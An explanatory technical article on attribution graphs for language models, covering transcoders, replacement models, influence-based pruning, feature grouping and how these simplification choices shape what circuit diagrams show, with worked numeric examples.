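# Simplifying attribution graphs: how pruning, grouping and layout affect what circuit diagrams of language models show

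## What an attribution graph is and why it is too large to read

An attribution graph is a record of how a language model arrived at one piece of output on one prompt. It shows the internal parts of the model that were active, connected by arrows, each with a number for how strongly one part influenced another. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in its current form in March 2025. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside neural networks produce their behavior.

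The raw graph is far too big to read. The circuit diagrams in papers often have only five or ten labelled boxes because someone discarded most of the graph, then merged and arranged what remained. A published diagram therefore depends on both the model and the choices of the person who simplified it. It is hard to tell from the diagram alone which of the two accounts for a given box or arrow.

### Inside the model

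A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, then converts the logits into probabilities. The computation runs through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the public research on attribution graphs, has 26. Each token in the prompt has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within one token's position, while attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025).

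Individual neurons in the MLP layers are hard to interpret in a diagram because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers with a much larger set of units, called features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that a transcoder often has at least 32 times as many features as there are numbers in its input. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many of those stand for something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas.

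A feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, using fixed weights. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. An active feature adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output. In a per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes to one layer, while in a cross-layer transcoder it also contributes to all later layers. Training minimizes the squared difference between the imitation and the real output, plus a penalty on activity that keeps most features inactive.

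The imitation is never perfect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest transcoders still had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the research model and 21.7% on Haiku.

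### The replacement model and its local version

A replacement model swaps the original model's MLP layers for transcoder features and keeps its attention layers. On the 18-layer model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. Even so, agreement on half of the prompts is a poor basis for claims about what the original did, and errors in early layers accumulate in later ones.

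Ameisen and colleagues solve this for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position), the denominators used in the model's normalisation steps, and the gap between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. They then hold the patterns and denominators fixed and add the gap back in as a constant. The result, called the local replacement model, matches the original model's activity and logits exactly on that prompt.

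The construction guarantees the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer by the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Testing whether the mechanisms agree requires making the same change in both models and comparing the effects.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the arithmetic simple. One feature's effect on another's input is a multiplication, and the effects of many features add up. The attribution graph records those multiplications.

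### Nodes, edges and a small sum

The graph has four kinds of node:

- Feature nodes, one for each feature at each position where it is active. The same feature active on two tokens makes two nodes.
- Input nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Output nodes, for the candidate next tokens. The circuit-tracer library takes the ten likeliest, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.
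- Error nodes, which carry the gap that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

An edge runs from a source node *s* to a target node *t*. When the source is a feature, the weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight between the two in the local replacement model. That linear weight sums over all the direct routes from source to target, whether they stay at one position or pass through attention layers to another. For input tokens and error nodes there is no separate activity to multiply by, and the edge is just the size of their push on the target.

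The input of a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the target is a feature for Texas. A Dallas feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, so its edge is 2.0. A feature for the word "state" has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2, so its edge is 0.6. An error node contributes −0.4. The total is 2.2, so if the threshold is 1, the Texas feature is active at 2.2.

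Without the Dallas feature, the total falls to 0.2, below the threshold, so the Texas feature does not activate. An experimenter can check this prediction by suppressing the Dallas feature in the original model. Simplifying the graph can also mislead. If the error node is left out because readers can't interpret it, the remaining edges add up to 2.6, a value that never occurred in the model.

This definition has two limits. First, because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues described a method for adding explanations of attention to the graph. Second, each graph covers a single prompt. In a joint review by people from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 +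 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### How big the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features per token. At that rate, a prompt of twenty tokens would have 2,000 feature nodes and about two million pairs of them. Roughly half of those pairs cannot be connected, because features influence only later layers and never earlier positions. That leaves around a million possible edges. The Haiku transcoder averaged 235 active features per token, which would give more than five million possible edges for a prompt of the same length. Ameisen and colleagues also put the count in the millions, even for short prompts.

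With Anthropic's default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports a range of 600 to 5,000 features for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B, and its own graph for the Dallas question had 1,182.

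A person then has to interpret these nodes one at a time. For each feature, they read snippets of text on which it is strongly active, look at which output tokens it raises or lowers, check its neighbours in the graph, and write a label. They then sort the labelled features into groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, put the full job at one to two researcher-hours per graph, a figure they take from Anthropic's case studies. Birardi and Paulo cite about two hours for someone with experience.

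The number of features to annotate depends heavily on the pruning threshold. Patel and colleagues had about 585 features per graph at their looser setting and between 40 and 80 at their stricter one, though they used the stricter setting on a different and simpler set of prompts.

### From two papers to thousands of graphs

Before Anthropic published its version, Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues had traced connections between transcoder features on single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs use essentially the same core logic, extended to cross-layer transcoders. They added a new pruning method, error nodes and an interactive viewer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper published the same day, used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

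Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders needed tools for models they could run. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote as Anthropic fellows. Decode Research built a browser version on Neuronpedia, a public site for looking at features. The first release included examples on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. By November, Hanna and colleagues had the library working on models of up to 14 billion parameters, though they still described labelling and grouping as "highly manual". EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own implementations, which reproduced many of the original findings but had some uninterpretable components and missing pieces.

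According to the joint review, people have made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. One person would need about three to seven working years to annotate them all, at one to two hours each. Presumably nobody has studied most of them closely.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. Over the past year it has turned towards work likely to matter for AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. The team also spends more time investigating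 real incidents of unwanted behaviour. A method that needs an hour or two of expert reading per prompt is hard to fit into this work unless someone can make the simplifying steps both quick and trustworthy.

### Four reductions, and three ways to be faithful

Researchers reduce a running model to a published diagram in four steps: they choose the units, prune the graph, group the remaining features, and draw the result. The first worked example in *Circuit Tracing* goes through all four. The 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The units are transcoder features, and pruning removes most of them. Three of the remaining features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features affect the same later nodes, so the paper groups them into one box, called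 a supernode. The finished drawing has the prompt at the bottom, the answer at the top, and three main paths between them, one for each letter.

The word "National" barely appears in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain. Its near-absence may come from the first reduction, before any pruning, but someone who saw only the drawing could easily conclude that the model had ignored the word.

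One sense in which such a diagram can be faithful is sufficiency, meaning how much of the model's behaviour the kept part of the graph accounts for. A common measure is the replacement score, the share of the influence running from the input tokens to the output that passes through the kept features. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure sufficiency for the small diagrams in their case studies, on the grounds that these leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Omitting such parts is reasonable in a narrative explanation, but the reader has no figure for how much is missing.

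Mechanistic faithfulness is how well the graph predicts the effects of changing parts of the original model. A graph can account for nearly everything and still predict these effects poorly, because training rewards the transcoder for matching the MLP outputs even if it computes them differently.

Drawing faithfulness is the degree to which a reader can recover the true graph from the picture without inferring anything false. If an arrow from Dallas to Austin runs behind a box marked Texas, it looks like two arrows, one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas to Austin, and the reader sees a reasoning step that the arrow does not represent. A picture can mislead in this way even when the numbers behind it are correct.

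In practice, a diagram can have one of these properties but not another. A hand-made diagram on Neuronpedia groups 21 features into five named boxes to show how Gemma-2-2B answers the Dallas question. Birardi and Paulo calculate a replacement score of only 0.30 for it, which means that about 70% of the influence from prompt to answer runs outside the boxes.

They also used the diagram's boxes to steer the model. For each of the other 49 US states, they took the matching question, suppressed the features tied to that state, and amplified features from the Dallas diagram. The answer switched to Austin in 38 of the 49 cases. Amplifying random features, equal in number and spread over the same layers, never produced that switch. So the labels on the boxes are largely right about what those features do, even though the diagram omits most of what the model did. The evidence is a little weaker than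 the count suggests, because a state counted as a success if any one of several combinations of boxes worked, and the suppressed features came from an automatic grouping, since nobody had drawn the other 49 graphs by hand. The experiment also left the arrows between the boxes largely untested, since steering towards Austin can succeed even if the diagram has the steps in the wrong order.

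## What the choice of units hides before pruning begins

Researchers must choose the nodes of an attribution graph before computing its edges. They have tried cross-layer transcoder features, per-layer transcoder features and the model's own neurons, and these can give different accounts of the same output. Anything the chosen units fail to represent is missing from the graph even before pruning, so pruning, grouping or drawing can't recover it.

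### Shorter paths

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on their 18-layer model, with 10 million features each. On one analogy prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones, so a person tracing a path through the cross-layer graph would have fewer links to interpret on average.

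Cross-layer features also left less of the computation to error nodes. For "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with cross-layer features and 0.37 with per-layer ones. The completeness score, which measures only how much of each node's direct input doesn't come from error nodes, was nearly the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78 respectively.

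Path length probably explains most of the gap in replacement scores. If every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, the share of influence that avoids error nodes along a 2.3-step path is 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60. With 78% and 3.7 steps, it is 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. Both figures are close to the reported scores, but this is a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt. If it holds, the two transcoders explain individual nodes about equally well, and the cross-layer graph scores higher mainly because it has fewer steps. In that case, we can't tell from the score whether the model takes those extra steps.

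*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a comparison of four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The Cross-Layer TopK design, which allocates active features across layers dynamically, scored 0.04 higher than Per-Layer TopK on replacement but only 0.008 higher on completeness. Both used 360 active features per token.

### Copenhagen, Copenhagen, Copenhagen

The 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The per-layer graph for this prompt contains a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, a few features in layer 1 replace this chain.

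The chain arises because, in many models, including this one, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, and the normalisation steps then shrink older information relative to newer. The model has to keep adding "Copenhagen" again to keep it legible. The diagram doesn't need seven boxes to show this. A long chain is also fragile, because if the transcoder misses one link, a researcher tracing backwards from the answer gets stuck there.

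The per-layer graph also shows some Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the later layers. Features can't act on earlier layers, so this "loop" zigzags forward between the two groups. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the original model does the same thing, their cross-layer graph is mechanistically unfaithful on this point. They did not establish that the model does this, and the per-layer transcoder also only approximates the original model.

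The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* offers a way to tell clutter from mechanism. If several layers keep adding to the same direction in the residual stream, they act like one large layer, and a single feature can stand for all of them. If one layer writes something different, which a later layer reads and transforms, the model has taken a separate step. By that standard, the Copenhagen chain is clutter, while the move from Copenhagen to Denmark looks like mechanism. The causal test is to cut the connection between the layers in the original model and check whether the behaviour persists.

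The team showed the failure in a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer has two neurons for each pair of inputs. The neurons for a and b compute ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If a and b differ, one of these neurons outputs 1 and the other 0; if they match, both output 0. One neuron in the second layer adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so its result is positive only when the inputs differ in both pairs.

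Both kinds of transcoder reproduced this network's outputs perfectly, but only the per-layer transcoder learned both steps. The cross-layer transcoder never activated any feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, including one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. Cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the real network, so the cross-layer transcoder's one-step account is wrong.

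The sparsity penalty penalizes such shortcuts lightly because it depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined into one long vector. If a feature writes to nine layers with equal strength, that length is only three times the length for one layer, because lengths combine as the square root of a sum of squares. Nine separate features would have nine times the total length. In GPT-2, the team's cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while a matched set of per-layer transcoders had roughly even numbers across layers.

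The choice of units can change the explanation of a model's output on a real prompt. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes any form of the word "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb features, and nearly everything in it leads back to the first two layers. A reader of the per-layer graph would conclude that much of the prediction comes from general grammar, with a correction from memory, while a reader of the cross-layer graph would conclude that the model is reproducing memorised text.

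The team admit that they can't rule out the second explanation, that the model really uses a lookup and the per-layer transcoder shows structure that isn't there. Their steering results support the first, though. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. A commenter replied that this might be just one missed feature. Another had tried a version of the team's preferred fix on Qwen 3, penalising each layer's output vector separately, and saw little change in how features spread across layers. For now, it makes sense to build both graphs for an important prompt and use interventions where they disagree.

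### Why the model looked there

Ameisen and colleagues call graphs with frozen attention "essentially useless" for some prompts. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt" the first time.

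A multiple-choice question shows the same gap. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but omits how the model picks out 1945.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly explain attention scores in terms of features. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, which determines how much information the "query" position takes from the "key" position. The score is the dot product of two vectors, each a linear function of the residual stream at one of the positions. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum of terms, with one term for every pair of features plus some terms for biases and errors. Researchers can then list the largest terms, but there are many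 to compare. A hundred features at each position make 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

For Aunt Sally, this found features for names of aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token. When the researchers removed those features from the key side of the relevant heads, which were about 3–10% of all heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens around "1945". How the model identified 1945 as correct is still partly unknown, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

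Sometimes the attention head that carries an edge matters more than the edge's endpoints. Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found strong edges from fairly generic features on "banana" in both graphs, and these features did not explain the different answers. The difference was in the heads, with one set attending when the colour fits the object and another when it doesn't. Scaling the output of a single one of these heads could flip the answer. An ordinary attribution graph adds up the contributions of all heads, so it loses this distinction before any pruning.

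Labelling edges by head is difficult because information can take so many routes between features. At each layer, it can pass through any of the heads or skip attention. With eight heads per layer, there are nine options at each layer, so two features ten layers apart have 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible routes between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by splitting the residual stream into features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge passes through at most one layer of attention. However, effects through the MLP layers are then no longer linear. Information that persists for ten layers presumably also needs a node in each of them, which brings back the long Copenhagen chains that cross-layer features had removed.

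OpenMOSS, a group that builds open interpretability tools, gives attention its own nodes. Its method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces attention layers with many small units, much as a transcoder replaces MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders on a two-layer model and traced an induction circuit, which handles the kind of repetition found in the Aunt Sally prompt. The model was too limited to show much else. In February 2026, OpenMOSS announced "Complete Replacement Models" as part of its *Llamascopium* project, applying the combination to whole language models.

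Since April 2026, anyone can make these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Attention units appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Clicking a triangle opens a list of the features, alone and in pairs, that contributed most to where the unit attended. Because the pairs are in a side panel, only the triangles are added to the drawing, and a static image of the graph still doesn't show why the model attended where it did.

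Another option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to remove most of its attention connections. Across ten pruned graphs, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to cover 90% of the attribution. The resulting circuits are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

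### Errors and silent features

Every trace that reaches an error node stops there. In most published case studies, enough of the graph remains to give an account of the model's behavior, but one example from Ameisen and colleagues is an exception. Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for a password-stealing macro. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what set off the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text like this because they saw little of it in training. Larger transcoders reduce the error, with diminishing returns.

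Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity sometimes explains what the model did. In Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and so don't appear in the graph. The graph can show where "basketball" came from, but not why the model answered at all. The same information is missing when a model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know.

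Adding every silent feature would put tens of millions of nodes in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues instead compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This requires a second graph, at worst roughly doubles the number of features to consider, and depends on a good guess about what to contrast. Someone who never suspected that the model had a "can't answer" mechanism would have no reason to try an invented name. They also suggest suppressing active features to see which silent ones switch on, but leave this for future work.

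### The case for neurons

Neurons are part of the original model, so they need no separate training and add no error nodes in the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used them as a baseline, setting all neuron activity below a threshold to zero. They chose the threshold so that the remaining activity was about as interpretable, by automatic scoring, as the features of their smallest transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the thresholded neurons on sparsity, reconstruction error and automatic interpretability scores.

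Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that this comparison tested the threshold as much as the neurons. The 2025 paper doesn't report the plainer comparison, which would keep the tracing method and replace the features with neurons, without a threshold. Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how much more the model favours "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their contribution to this difference, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the difference. When they instead set only those 200 to their average activity, the difference nearly vanished.

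The team measured neurons inside the MLP layer, where each has its own nonlinearity, instead of measuring the layer's output. This made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a more accurate method to estimate each neuron's contribution. With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which break up a layer's activity instead of imitating its computation. The result weakens the common assumption that any readable circuit needs learned features, but it doesn't overturn the 2025 comparison, because the experiment did not include cross-layer transcoders.

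Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a broader case for neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing it.

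These tests cover individual neurons and the model's general performance, but not whether a graph of neurons correctly explains how the model handles a prompt. Random text is also an easy comparison. Still, the small rise in loss is surprising given the poor results of thresholded neurons in 2025. The two teams used different models, thresholds and measures, any of which could explain the difference. Arora and colleagues suspect that newer architectures favour sparse neurons, especially designs like Qwen's that send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks.

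Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread the evidence for superposition, the idea that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main job. Cammarata warns that this number depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to steam engines could reasonably count as having one job or two.

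The choice of units can change what the parts of a circuit appear to do. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found neurons that help it complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Each neuron suppresses years before the starting year and promotes years after it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traced the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year. Another worked only for starting years from 6 to 14. A diagram of these features would look more like a collection of special cases than the few general comparisons that a diagram of the neurons would suggest. The researchers selected the features using only the year 1711, which may exaggerate the contrast.

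Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For subject–verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of the effect. For the Dallas question, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand.

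## Pruning by influence, step by step

Whichever units researchers choose, the graph comes out too big, so they have to decide which nodes to remove. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by influence, which counts a node's effect on the output along every path in the graph. Keeping the nodes with the strongest direct edges to the output would be simpler, but it could remove important features that act mainly through other nodes. In the Dallas example, a Dallas feature might act on the answer almost entirely through a Texas feature. The circuit-tracer library also ranks nodes by influence, so this rule determines what people first see when they open a graph made with the library.

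### From edge weights to influence

The calculation starts from a matrix with one row and one column for every node. The entry in row *t* and column *s* is the weight of the edge from *s* to *t*. The first step takes the absolute value of every weight, and the second divides each row by its total so that a node's inputs add up to 1. In the resulting matrix, A, each entry is the share of *t*'s input that comes directly from *s*. Input tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

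A covers paths of one step. Multiplying A by itself gives A², whose entries cover paths of two steps, with the strength of a path being the product of the shares along it. A³ covers three steps, and so on. The sum of all these covers every path in the graph:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Edges only run forward through the model, so there is a longest path, and beyond it all the terms are zero. A computer doesn't have to add the terms one at a time, because the same sum equals

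B = (I − A)^−1 − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The influence of a node is its entry in the output token's row of B. If the graph has several candidate output tokens, the influence is an average over their rows, weighted by the probability that the model gives each token.

A node's influence is also the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each node, the walk moves to one of that node's inputs, with a probability equal to the input's share. It ends at an input token or an error node.

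A small invented example graph has two input tokens (a and b), three features (f1, f2 and f3) and one output (L). The output receives 6 from f1, 3 from f2 and −1 from f3. Feature f1 gets all its input from a, and f3 gets all its input from b. Feature f2 gets 1 from a and 3 from b.

Without the minus sign, L's inputs add up to 10, so the shares of f1, f2 and f3 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are also their influences, since each has only one path to L. Token a reaches L through f1 and f2, so its influence is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.675. Token b reaches L through f2 and f3, so its influence is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325.

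### Where the cut falls

The next step sorts the nodes from most to least influential. It keeps them from the top down until their combined share of the total influence reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 by default.

| Node | Influence | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.675 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| f1 | 0.600 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| b | 0.325 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| f2 | 0.300 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
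| f3 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.85, pruning keeps a, f1 and b but removes f2 and f3, the only nodes through which b reached the output. The drawing therefore shows b with no connections, and a reader would conclude that b played no part in the answer, even though nearly a third of the backward walks end there.

Raising the threshold to 0.96 brings back f2 and reconnects b, but f3, the only feature that worked against the output, is still missing. The edges into L now add up to 9 instead of the true sum of 8, so the pruned graph overstates the support for the answer. Feature f3 returns only when the threshold reaches 1 and nothing is pruned.

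These results follow the pseudocode published by Ameisen and colleagues, which keeps nodes as long as the running total is no higher than the threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a slightly different rule, which keeps the smallest number of top nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold. That version also keeps the node that takes the total past the threshold, so it would keep f2 at 0.85 and everything at 0.96. One extra node makes no practical difference in a graph of hundreds. The two versions agree at the default of 0.8, where b loses both its routes.

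The pseudocode is best read as a sketch. It has no step that handles stranded nodes like b or protects input tokens from removal. Taken literally, it would also delete the output nodes, which have no outgoing edges and therefore no influence. It also multiplies B by the output probabilities in the wrong order for a matrix with targets as rows, which would give every node an influence of zero. The paper's text describes the calculation correctly. Anyone writing their own version has to decide how to treat tokens and stranded nodes, and should probably report that decision because it affects the drawing.

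Pruning can also affect research that uses the shape of the graph as data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for signs of faulty reasoning in statistics of pruned graphs, such as the number of edges and the length of the shortest path from an input token to an output. Its hypothesis is that a fragmented graph may indicate a failed computation. In the invented example, pruning at a threshold of 0.85 splits the graph in two, although the computation was connected and did not fail. Such statistics can still predict errors well, but they partly measure the effects of pruning.

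### What 80% of the influence means

A threshold of 0.8 preserves 80% of whatever produced the output only in a loose sense. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds in roughly these terms, but add the qualification "very roughly speaking".

The influences in the example add up to 2 because every backward walk visits two nodes, a feature and then a token, and each visit counts in full. In general, the total equals the average number of steps in a walk. The threshold sets the share of all visits to keep. At 0.8, the example keeps 80% of the visits, but the only complete path left runs from a through f1 to L, and 60% of the walks take it.

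Pruning breaks a path if it removes any node on it, so long paths are more likely to be broken than short ones. Graphs built with per-layer transcoders have longer paths than those built with cross-layer transcoders, so the same threshold may preserve different amounts of each.

### Pruning the edges

Once the unwanted nodes are gone, the algorithm recalculates the shares and influences on the smaller graph and ranks the edges. The score of an edge is

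score(s→t) = A(s→t) × influence(t)

or the share of the target's input that the edge supplies, multiplied by how much the target matters. For edges that lead straight to an output token, the token's probability takes the place of the influence. The algorithm then keeps the top edges up to 98% of the total score.

With the node threshold at 0.96, five edges remain in the example. Their scores are 0.67 for f1 to L, 0.67 for a to f1, 0.33 for f2 to L, 0.25 for b to f2 and 0.08 for a to f2. The first four make up about 96% of the total, so an edge threshold of 0.98 keeps all five. The sample code in the circuit-tracer paper by Hanna and colleagues uses 0.95 for edges, which would remove the edge from a to f2. The drawing would then show two separate chains, one from each token, even though f2 got a quarter of its input from a.

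When the node threshold is 0.85, f1 is the only feature left, so recalculating the shares in the second round raises its share of L's input from 60% to 100%. Edge pruning therefore preserves 98% of what the first round left, regardless of how much that round removed.

Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. If the number of nodes falls tenfold, the number of possible pairs of nodes falls about a hundredfold. Pruning typically reduces the number of edges in Anthropic's graphs by a factor of about 500, so the edge threshold presumably contributes another factor of about five.

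### Building only part of the graph

Computing the full graph for a long prompt is wasteful, because pruning discards most of it. Finding all the edges into one node takes one backward pass, which runs from that node back through the model towards the input, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. Memory use grows faster, because the matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes. With the 235 active features per token that Ameisen and colleagues measured on Haiku, a 1,000-token prompt would have 235,000 feature nodes and a matrix of about 55 billion entries.

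Their alternative is to build the graph greedily, starting at the output:

1. Compute the edges into the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far, treating nodes whose own inputs are still unknown as if they were error nodes.
3. Take the most influential of these unexplored nodes and compute the edges into them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the graph has a set number of explored nodes.

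In the example, the first step finds f1, f2 and f3, with influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the procedure explores one feature at a time, it explores f1 next and finds token a, then explores f2 and finds token b. If it stops there, it underestimates b's influence as 0.225, because it hasn't followed the path through f3. The estimates are never too high, since exploring more nodes can only add paths. A feature that acts through many minor nodes is the most likely to be underestimated, because the procedure may never explore enough of them to measure its full influence.

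Hanna and Ameisen limited their graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, periodically updating the influence estimates. This took a few seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter model. The same limit is the default in circuit-tracer. At 100 active features per token, it has no effect on prompts of up to about 75 tokens, so most of the short prompts in published examples are probably unaffected. In longer prompts, the limit leaves out some features before anyone sets a pruning threshold, and raising the threshold afterwards can't restore them.

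### Scoring what is left

Ameisen and colleagues judge a graph by its completeness and replacement scores, which both depend on influence. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains that the completeness score is an average over nodes, weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score covers whole paths from the input tokens to the output, weighted by strength.

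The replacement score is the chance that the backward walk reaches a token without hitting an error node, and the completeness score is the chance that a single step avoids one. To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the pruned nodes as errors too.

With a threshold of 0.85, the example graph has a replacement score of 0.6. Its completeness is higher, at 0.75, because completeness also includes the fully explained input of f1, along with the 60% of L's input that is left. With a threshold of 0.96, the replacement score rises to 0.90 and completeness to 0.95. Both scores are very high even though the graph has lost the only feature working against the answer.

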